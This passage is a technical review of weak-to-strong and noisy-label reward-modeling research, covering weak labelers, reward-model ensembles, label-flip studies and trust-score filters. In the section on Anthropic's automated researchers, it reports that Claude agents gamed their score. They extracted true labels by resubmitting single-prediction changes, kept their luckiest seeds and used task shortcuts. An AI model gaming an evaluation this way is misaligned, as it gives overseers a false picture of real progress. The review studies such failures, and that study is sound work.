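OpenAI's reward-modeling data are private, but *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Llama-3.2-1B labeled comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B did so for Qwen3-8B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters). Each small model trained on the true labels for half of a dataset, then relabeled the other half, which gave the larger model about 3,900 to 57,700 comparisons to train on. Le and colleagues then tested the larger models on the same dataset and on the other two for the same quality.

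On their home datasets, the students beat their labelers in 9 of 12 cases, by 1.2 points on average, and finished 1.0 point below the ceiling. The gaps between labeler and ceiling are so small here that the share a student recovers can become meaningless. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the labeler scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05%, and the student 88.79%, which counts as recovering more than 1,000% of the 0.08-point gap. The standard deviation between random seeds was about half a point, several times the gap.

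The test on other datasets is harsher. The Llama models that learned from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, scored as follows:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler, true HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, weak HelpSteer3 labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, true HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, true labels from the tested dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

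On Anthropic Helpful, the student did barely better than chance, which a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would not have noticed. It scored 18.2 points below a model trained on Anthropic Helpful, and 11.7 of those points remained when the large model was trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, so the weak labels were not the main cause.

On average, too, students trained plainly on weak labels fell 6.37 points short on other datasets. Moving between datasets accounted for 5.22 of those points and the weak labels for only 1.15. The students also beat their labelers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, by 2.4 points on average, twice their advantage on the dataset they were trained on. So the advantage over the labeler usually carried over, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. High accuracy often failed to carry over, but students trained on true labels would have had much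 of the same trouble.

The datasets also differ in what counts as a good answer. Several human annotators graded the answers in HelpSteer3, while UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4. The preferred answers averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts, different writing styles and different labeling rules. The home dataset's raters might have approved some of the answers that appear to be errors on a new dataset.

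The confidence loss also left reward-model students 1.56 points below the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on, compared with 1.01 for plain training, and 6.27 points below it on other datasets, compared with 6.37. It didn't help overall, which is consistent with the language tasks. There, the loss helped most when the student was far larger than the labeler, and these students had only five to eight times as many parameters as their labelers.

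Anchor, the paper's own method, penalises the student for moving its internal activations far from those of a frozen copy of the original large model. It cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 and eliminated the average shortfall on the dataset the student was trained on. This suggests that plain training overwrites some of what pretraining taught the student about good answers. However, Anchor did not work everywhere. The Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its labeler's 59.4%.

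### A search by AI agents

Jiaxin Wen, who led the experiment with hurried readers and programmers, later worked on weak labelers at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. Each copy had its own workspace and could share findings with the others. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the weak labeler and Qwen3-4B-Base was the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. The test examples came from the training datasets and two other benchmarks.

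Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and produced a method that recovered 97%.

Several of the agents' methods compare the weak label with the large model's own preference before deciding how much to trust the label. One, which recovered 78%, uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that each label is right. It combines the untrained student's preference, collected using several prompt wordings and both answer orders, with an estimate of the labeler's error rate based on features such as the labeler's confidence.

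Suppose the student puts the chance that answer A is better at 80%, and the labeler picks B. If such labels are right 60% of the time, the chance that A is better is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%, and the method favours A. If they are right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 31% and the method keeps the label. When the student starts at 50%, the method can only repeat the labeler's choice.

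That last case seems to be what happened when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective. But the technical post identifies it as the 78% method, so the 97% method has no reported result on a production model.

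The method that recovered 97% of the gap also transferred to two other tasks on the same small models. After some tuning of its settings, it recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematical answers and 47% in checking code. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied on the untrained student's answers, which were much weaker on that task.

The agents also gamed the score. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the gap recovered. That let them do the following:

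- One agent changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and saw from the score whether the change was right. With 1,000 test questions and a 10-point gap between labeler and ceiling, each correct answer adds 0.01 to the score, so this reveals one true label at a time.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next.
- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak labeler.
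- On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually right.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. But the remaining entries also benefited from the test set, because the agents kept whichever ideas scored best on it. The 97% is therefore the best of many attempts chosen partly by their scores against the correct answers. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the method works, but the Sonnet 4 result is a reason to doubt that such methods work on larger models without more effort.

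### What the student's confidence reveals

None of these studies reports whether a student is less certain where its labeler was wrong. Their accuracy figures still limit how useful the student's disagreement with its labeler can be. In a two-option task, when student and labeler give different answers, exactly one of them is right. If they differ on a share D of cases, and the student's accuracy exceeds the labeler's by G, then the labeler is the one in the wrong in this share of their disagreements:

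(1 + G/D) / 2

If a labeler is right on 65 of 100 comparisons and the ceiling is 75, a reward model that recovers 10% of the gap is right on 66. If the model differs from its labeler on 15 comparisons, the labeler is wrong on 8 of them and right on 7. A developer who rechecks all 15 finds 8 of the labeler's 35 errors, compared with about 5 in a random 15. If the model instead recovered 60% of the gap and differed on 20 comparisons, rechecking them would find 13 errors. The small gains on reward modeling therefore imply that a reward model's disagreement is weak evidence that the labeler is wrong, unless the model seldom disagrees, in which case its disagreements miss most of the errors.

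The student's uncertainty may be more informative because the labels are probabilities. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated on language and chess tasks, so labels with 60% confidence were right about 60% of the time. Suppose half of the labels have 60% confidence and half have 95%. The labeler then makes 89% of its mistakes in the less confident half. A student that reproduces these probabilities would detect the labeler's errors with an AUROC of about 0.75, even if it had learned nothing beyond what the labeler knew. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the labeler's confidence to choose which labels to train on, and *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the labeler.

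The weak labeler's calibration comes from training on true labels in the same dataset, which an ordinary developer lacks. It learned from those labels both what to answer and how often it would be wrong. People who rate a system beyond their ability get no such training, and in earlier experiments the confidence of judges and hurried programmers was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. A labeler's calibration may also fail on unfamiliar data. The Llama labeler that scored 74% on HelpSteer3 scored 53% on Anthropic Helpful, and Le and colleagues did not report whether its confidence fell to match.

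Burns and colleagues came closest to measuring whether a student's uncertainty catches its labeler's errors. For the language tasks, they plotted how often students agreed with correct labels and how often they agreed with wrong ones. If those rates are a and b, the AUROC of disagreement as a yes-or-no flag for wrong labels is (1 + a − b)/2. In the invented example above, it is 0.67 for the smaller student and 0.78 for the larger one. They found that larger students copy fewer mistakes, which suggests that their disagreement is also a better flag. They didn't report how well the student's uncertainty flags wrong labels, with or without the confidence loss.

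No one measured disagreement within an ensemble of students. Le and colleagues trained students with three random seeds and had the true label for every comparison the students learned from, but they used the seeds only to average accuracy. Their labelers' scores also varied between seeds, so the three students may have learned from different labels, in which case some of the disagreement between them would come from the labelers. Anthropic's agents came closest to testing student uncertainty. They estimated the uncertainty of each of their test predictions and extracted the true labels for the five least certain, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues don't report how many of those five predictions were wrong.

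## Reward-model ensembles trained on randomly flipped labels

An experimenter who uses a small labeler can't control the errors it makes. Another line of work introduces errors deliberately by reversing a fixed share of correct labels, then trains reward-model ensembles, which the studies of weak labelers lacked. This work mainly aimed to stop a model in training from exploiting a faulty reward model, not to find the reversed labels.

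### A large reward model in place of the truth

Overoptimization occurs when a policy, the model trained against a reward model, keeps gaining reward while its answers get worse. Measuring this with people would take new ratings at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model scored two answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Because the gold model can score any new answer, the true reward can be measured throughout the policy's training.

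They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change so that its answers earn more reward. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stay fixed, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The distance from the original policy can then be calculated from n, as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

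With d as the square root of KL, the true reward in best-of-n sampling follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers per prompt, and is back at its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

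The label gap in this design is zero because the labels always match the gold model, so every error comes from the proxy. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation, because real labelers sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### A quarter of the labels reversed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the design with open models and added wrong labels. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion and their proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model labeled which answer was better, and the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels. They don't describe how they chose which labels to flip, but they call the change "label noise", which suggests a random choice.

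Coste and colleagues based their 25% label-flip rate on how often human annotators disagree, but raters' disagreement rate is different from their error rate. If two raters each err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so raters who err 25% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The paper puts typical human agreement at 60 to 75%, which under the same assumption corresponds to error rates of 15 to 28%. The 25% figure is therefore plausible but near the top of the range.

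A reward model can still learn the right order from randomly flipped labels, but it needs more of them than it would need clean ones. The better answer's lead over the worse one falls from 100 percentage points with clean labels to 50 with 25% flips and 30 with 35%. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 4 times as many labels at 25% flips and 11 times as many at 35%. Random flips therefore act much like a shortage of data, which an ensemble is well suited to detect.

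### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data. The members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The policy then received one of three combined rewards, where Rᵢ(a) is member i's score for answer a and k is the number of members:

Mean: R(a) = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(a)

Lowest score: R(a) = min Rᵢ(a)

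Mean minus variance: R(a) = mean − λ × variance

The constant λ sets the price of disagreement. Invented scores for three answers to one prompt show how the rules differ:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Lowest score | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.004 |
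| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.35 | 3.00 |

One member's high score puts answer 2 above answer 1 under the mean, and the other two rules reverse the order. With λ at 0.1 instead of 0.5, answer 2 would score 2.27 and still beat answer 1. Answer 3 wins under all three rules even if it is a poor answer with a flaw that every member fails to detect, because members that make the same error don't disagree.

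The rules also need scores on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so each member can add its own constant for each prompt. If one member scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, they agree completely about the preference, yet each answer's scores have a variance of 4. The second member always gives the lowest score, so taking the minimum uses only that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

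### What the ensembles improved

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model. They improved the gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. With flipped labels, using the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not.

Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the policy then performed markedly worse. The ensembles kept their advantage in a further test with 35% of the labels flipped. Ensembles of four and five reward models worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably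 worse.

A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale has its zero, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the answer from a single reward model, with 25% flips:

| Optimization and reward-model size | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
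| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from averaging the ensemble's scores. The variance penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 points, and the two smaller gains are about the size of the spread between single models. The penalty matters more in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing and can move toward answers that one faulty member overrates.

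The experiment used its ground truth, the gold model, for tuning as well as scoring. In the main reinforcement-learning comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty with the best final performance, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. Most reasonable values of λ worked, so the choice of λ probably matters less.

### A better policy is not a better flag

These results support the claim that penalizing disagreement improves the final policy. Coste and colleagues did not test whether disagreement also identifies the flipped labels. They had the flipped pairs and the five members' scores, but did not compare disagreement on flipped pairs with disagreement on the others.

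The closest measurement is the average variance during reinforcement learning. It started much higher with 25% of labels flipped than with clean labels, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Flips therefore raise disagreement overall, but these averages are over the policy's new answers, which have no labels, and a uniform rise would not help find the flipped pairs.

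There is little reason to expect an ensemble's uncertainty to identify randomly flipped labels, because the spread of its members' scores depends on the pair of answers and not on the label, unless the members have memorized the label. Coste and colleagues trained each member for five passes over the data, long enough to fit some of the flipped labels, so a fair test would score each pair with members that were not trained on it.

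Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did check their corrections against the list of flips. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A margin computed from the model's own probabilities takes the place of the score difference. Luo and colleagues add a reliability weight w to each label. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the label's probability becomes

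w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

For p = 0.1, a weight of 1 leaves p at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed and gives 0.9. A penalty on low weights keeps a label at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons, some of them randomly flipped, and compared the method with plain DPO and with PLC-DPO, a rival correction. Another reward model judged the answers against those of a model that plain DPO had trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good:

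| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Win rate, PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Win rate, reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of the reliability weights' correction that fell on flipped pairs | 26% | 43% | 51% |

PLC-DPO matched the best policy, although it corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance. Luo and colleagues calculated the corrections from the final model, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training. Even so, a good final policy is weak evidence that a method can find wrong labels.

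The reliability weights found more of the flipped labels but still missed most. Luo and colleagues flagged 30 to 31% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59. Some of the unflipped labels they flagged may be real errors, because the original labels came from GPT-4 and were not perfect. The method flags labels that contradict the model, so the result is not evidence about an ensemble's spread.

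### When the members share their errors

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data, whose errors need not be random. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the same source, the reward models had almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 new answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

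Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining scored lower. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore did better. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models' win rates over the original policy were 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining. Random flips also leave the true order of the answers intact, so their design was a mild test of shared errors.

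Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced five habits even when the ensemble's members had been pretrained differently. For example, about half of a chat assistant's answers became lists, though lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every member rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

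Their explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty well where the preferred answer is in doubt but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into that region, where all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They drew more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization.

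Measured overoptimization also depended on the evaluator. It was lower with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. An evaluator trained on the same labels can share the errors it is meant to detect. A better-trained copy of the proxy would have the same weakness if it replaced the gold model.

### Disagreement and the reward model's own mistakes

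Later work measures uncertainty more directly, but mostly treats its labels as correct. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fitted ten reward models to the same data, about 50,000 comparisons, and the models still disagreed about identical answers. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) checked an ensemble's disagreement against a synthetic oracle, a stand-in for true preferences like the gold model, and found that disagreement was informative about the ensemble's errors. They also trained two language models against each other, one to write answers that divide the ensemble and one to write answers that don't. After training, there was a larger share of comparisons in which the ensemble's members disagreed strongly and the ensemble preferred the opposite answer from the oracle.

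However, their framework assumes that the training labels are drawn from the true preferences. Under that assumption, disagreement between ensemble members can reveal the reward model's own mistakes, but this doesn't show whether disagreement also reveals mistakes the model has learned from a rater. Formenti and colleagues also caution that members may agree on a wrong preference.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty methods, each of which gives an answer a score and a margin of error. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, and as correct if it matches the recorded preference. A reward model that has learned its raters' shared mistake would therefore count as both confident and correct. Model size and the starting model affected the results most, and the comparison favours starting from models already tuned for reward modeling. That may improve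 accuracy and calibration, but ensemble members that all start from the same tuned model may also inherit the same errors.

### Random flips and errors that follow a rule

Deliberately flipping labels remains a standard test. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses flip rates of 0, 20 and 40%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) rejects uniform flips as a model of human error and makes the chance of a flip depend on the content and on how the two answers relate.

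In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models kept nearly all their accuracy when the training ratings had a systematic shift, but accuracy on a standard benchmark fell to 80.4% with 25% random labels and 75.7% with 50%. The shift imitates badly calibrated raters, such as those who mark every answer one step too high but still rank the answers correctly. The results therefore don't carry over to mistakes that reverse preferences, such as preferring false citations.

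Luo and colleagues simulated flips that do reverse them. In their simulations, a weighted sum of an answer pair's features determines the true preference, and the fitted weights can be wrong in size or in direction. They flipped 10 to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. Averaged over the flip rates, the fitted weights pointed away from the true ones by these angles:

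| Training | Random flips | Flips that follow a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| Plain DPO on flipped labels | 22° | 34° |
| Reliability weights on flipped labels | 22° | 32° |

Flips that follow a feature turned the learned preferences further from the truth, and correction reversed little of that change. Correction did reduce the total error of the weights, from 0.63 to 0.38 under random flips and from 0.67 to 0.53 under feature-based flips, mainly by restoring the weights' size.

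The method performed best when Luo and colleagues flipped only clear-cut comparisons, in which the better answer had at least a 97% chance of winning. It then found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other labels. Human raters tend to err on harder pairs, where no method can do so well. Even someone who knew the true score difference d and thought a flip was as likely as not would misjudge whether a single label had been flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 3% for a difference of 3.5 and 38% for a difference of 0.5.

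Luo and colleagues prove that their method can identify flipped labels on clear comparisons even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, but only if the first fit points roughly in the right direction. Random flips usually leave it pointing that way, but flips that depend on a feature can turn it away even when they affect only a minority of labels. The model then contradicts some correct labels, and the method marks those labels as unreliable.

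## Scores that predict which weak labels are wrong

Luo and colleagues looked for flipped labels by comparing each label with the preferences of a model trained on all of them. Researchers who use a weak labeler can also examine the labeler itself by recording its internal activations, reading the probability it gives each option, and asking it the same question many times. Several groups have turned these signals into scores that predict whether a label is right.

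### A network that scores the labeler's answers

In *Trust Functions*, three researchers at Johns Hopkins University train a small neural network to predict whether a weak labeler's answer is correct. The method has five steps.

1. The weak labeler answers questions from a source dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the labeler's activations in its last layer at the final token of each answer. For the smallest labeler, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
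3. They train the small network to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right.
4. The labeler then answers questions from a target dataset, and the network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
5. The student trains only on the answers with the highest trust scores.

The researchers used the activations from after the answer because those before it contain much less information. In a side test on chess puzzles, the network detected wrong moves with an AUROC of 0.96 from the activations at the end of the answer and 0.74 from those at the end of the question. The lower figure probably reflects how hard the puzzle looks to the labeler, which has not yet produced a move at that point. The AUROC rose as the network trained on more puzzles with known solutions, from 0.76 with 100 puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

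The main results cover three domains. Calibration error is in percentage points, and the last column shows what share of the labels kept for training were correct.

| Domain | Labeler | Source of known answers | Target | AUROC | Calibration error | Correct among kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | Five other question sets | 0.92 | 3 | 98% |
| Mathematics | Gemma3-1B | GSM8K | MATH | 0.84 | 14 | 95% |
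| Harder mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | Omni-MATH | 0.83 | 11 | 69% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B | Lichess puzzles | Other Lichess puzzles | 0.91 | 2 | 95% |

The 0.92 AUROC for knowledge questions is an average of five results. The AUROC was 1.00 on three sets of science questions (OpenBookQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC), 0.85 on SciQ, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. With another labeler, OLMo2-1B, it was 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA.

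The perfect scores are suspicious because the labeler answered only 39% of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly, yet the network could tell almost without error which of the labeler's answers were right. The network may have seen the questions before. Its training set had about 100,000 MMLU questions, but the MMLU exam has fewer than 16,000. A larger training file distributed with MMLU contains questions from other multiple-choice sets, which seem to include ARC and OpenBookQA.

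Such an overlap would also explain why networks trained and tested on the same question set had a lower average AUROC (0.82) than the network trained on MMLU (0.92). The researchers attribute the difference to the size of the MMLU training set, which may be part of the reason. The results for SciQ, SocialIQA and mathematics, between 0.69 and 0.85, probably better indicate how the method would perform on questions new to the network.

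### What filtering did for the student

The researchers compared the trust network with other ways of choosing training examples. Every method kept the same number of labels for a given question set. The table shows the accuracy of two students, OLMo2-13B trained on labels from OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-8B trained on labels from Qwen3-0.6B. For each student, one column averages all five knowledge sets and the other averages only SciQ and SocialIQA, where the overlap seems less likely.

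| How the training labels were chosen | OLMo2-13B, five sets | OLMo2-13B, two sets | Qwen3-8B, five sets | Qwen3-8B, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| No filter, random choice | 74.7% | 78.9% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| Labeler's own confidence | 75.1% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 80.6% |
| Labeler's confidence after five solved examples | 77.9% | 79.6% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
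| Agreement of two labelers | 76.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 78.4% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 79.1% |
| Trust network | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 81.9% |

For OLMo2-13B on all five sets, the trust network beat random choice by 6.2 points and came within 0.3 points of true labels. Much of that advantage comes from OpenBookQA, where unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2% and trusted labels raised it to 78.8%. On the two sets without the apparent overlap, the advantage over random choice was 1.4 points. Compared with using the labeler's own confidence after five solved examples, the trust network did 0.8 points better for OLMo2-13B and 0.6 points worse for Qwen3-8B. So the trust network may be only slightly better than a well-prompted labeler's own confidence, which needs just a few solved examples.

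The paper reports that the trust network recovered 96% of the possible gain for OLMo2-13B, calculated as (80.9 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8). It measures this gain from the untrained student's score, whereas Burns and colleagues measured performance gap recovered from the labeler's score. Unfiltered labels recover 12% on the paper's measure. Starting from the labeler's 43.1% instead, unfiltered labels would recover 83% and trusted labels 99%, which makes the filter look much less necessary.

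The researchers compared public reward models that other developers had trained on other data, and used the best of three for each question set. For Qwen3-8B, choosing labels by their scores was worse than choosing at random. In mathematics, a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters did better. Training the Qwen3-4B student on the labels it ranked highest gave 23.3% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 22.0% for the trust network and 22.9% for true answers. With a stronger labeler and student, the trust network scored higher, at 27.9% to 27.5%. The researchers did not examine how uncertain the reward models' scores were.

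In chess, training on the labels the filter trusted sometimes worked better than training on the official solutions. The Qwen3-14B student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on trusted labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions. Replacing the 4.7% of trusted moves that didn't match the official solutions lowered accuracy slightly, to 43.6%. A chess engine often rated the labeler's "wrong" move above the official one, so some of the apparent label errors were errors in the official solutions. Most of the gain must have come from which puzzles the filter kept, since correcting the labels hardly changed accuracy. A student's accuracy therefore reflects more than the filter's ability to find wrong labels, and AUROC is a better measure of that ability.

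### How many labels to keep, and which ones disappear

For the knowledge questions, the researchers kept as many labels as the labeler had got right, up to 2,000. Every method kept the same number, so the comparison is fair. But setting that number requires the true answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well anyone could choose a cut-off in practice.

They also tried a procedure that needs only a small sample with known answers. For each cut-off, it takes the error rate r among the n sample labels above the cut-off and adds a safety margin:

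Upper bound on the error rate = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. The developer keeps as many labels as possible while holding the bound below a target. With a sample of 3,000 chess puzzles, a target of 10% and δ = 0.1, the procedure kept about 16% of the labels, and their actual error rate was below 10%. At that cut-off n is about 474, so the margin is 4.9 percentage points and the measured error rate in the sample could be at most about 5%.

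This guarantee holds for a cut-off fixed in advance, but the procedure tries up to 3,000 cut-offs and picks one. A standard correction for trying so many raises the margin to 10.4 points, which exceeds the 10% target, so no cut-off passes. The researchers therefore relied on the uncorrected bound. They suggest testing fewer cut-offs, or choosing the cut-off on one sample and checking it on another.

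The filter mainly discards hard problems. When Qwen3-1.7B labeled Omni-MATH, the network kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems (71%) but only 51 of the 1,847 in the two hardest groups (about 3%). About 80% of the labels it kept for the easiest problems were right, compared with about 20% for the hardest, so its high scores on hard problems were usually mistaken.

Discarding hard cases can help the student. The researchers tested this on random chess puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the trusted ones. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.7% for a 4-billion-parameter student but fell from 38.1% to 35.9% for a 14-billion-parameter one. An easier training set seems to help small students and hold back larger ones, which matter most when the labeler is much weaker.

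### Where the trust network fails

The method needs true labels from some dataset, though not from the target one. This requirement is reasonable when an easier, well-studied dataset exists, as MATH does for the harder competition problems. It is less reasonable for questions that no one can check, because the network can't learn what the labeler's errors look like on them.

How well the score works also depends on the task's format. A network trained on chess moves and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Reward modeling compares two long answers, and none of these experiments trained or tested the trust network on such comparisons.

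The biggest obstacle is that no one can read a human rater's internal state in this way. A developer could record how confident raters say they are, but in experiments with human judges, a single cut-off on stated confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.56 to 0.68. The trust-network results therefore apply when the rater is a model whose activations the developer can record, and they probably overstate how well the same idea would work for people.

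### Asking the labeler more than once

Weak labels can be scored without access to the labeler's activations by asking it several versions of each question. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) did this by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions and having GPT-4o reword mathematics problems. They then calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if five versions produce the same answer and 1.52 bits if two answers come up twice each and another comes up once. They kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

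With Llama2-7B as the labeler, label accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose on all four datasets. The fixed 50% cut-off discards the questions on which the labeler's answer changes with the wording, but the paper doesn't report how hard those questions were. The filter usually improved the student's accuracy. A Llama3-8B student rose from 78.6% to 86.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 44.8% to 47.6% on MMLU. In some cases the filter lowered accuracy, as with a Mistral-7B student that fell from 50.9% to 45.8% on MMLU.

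Guo and Yang also tried keeping every question and giving inconsistent answers less weight. The weight of an answer that makes up a share p of the labeler's replies is

Weight = e^(p/0.2) / (sum of e^(q/0.2) over the shares q of all distinct answers)

If the labeler gives one answer three times and another twice, the answers get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. For a four-to-one split, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. With the Llama3-8B student, weighting did better than the filter on MMLU (50.5% against 47.6%) and worse on HellaSwag (84.8% against 86.1%). Weighting keeps the hard questions in the training set, which may matter more on MMLU because it covers 57 subjects.

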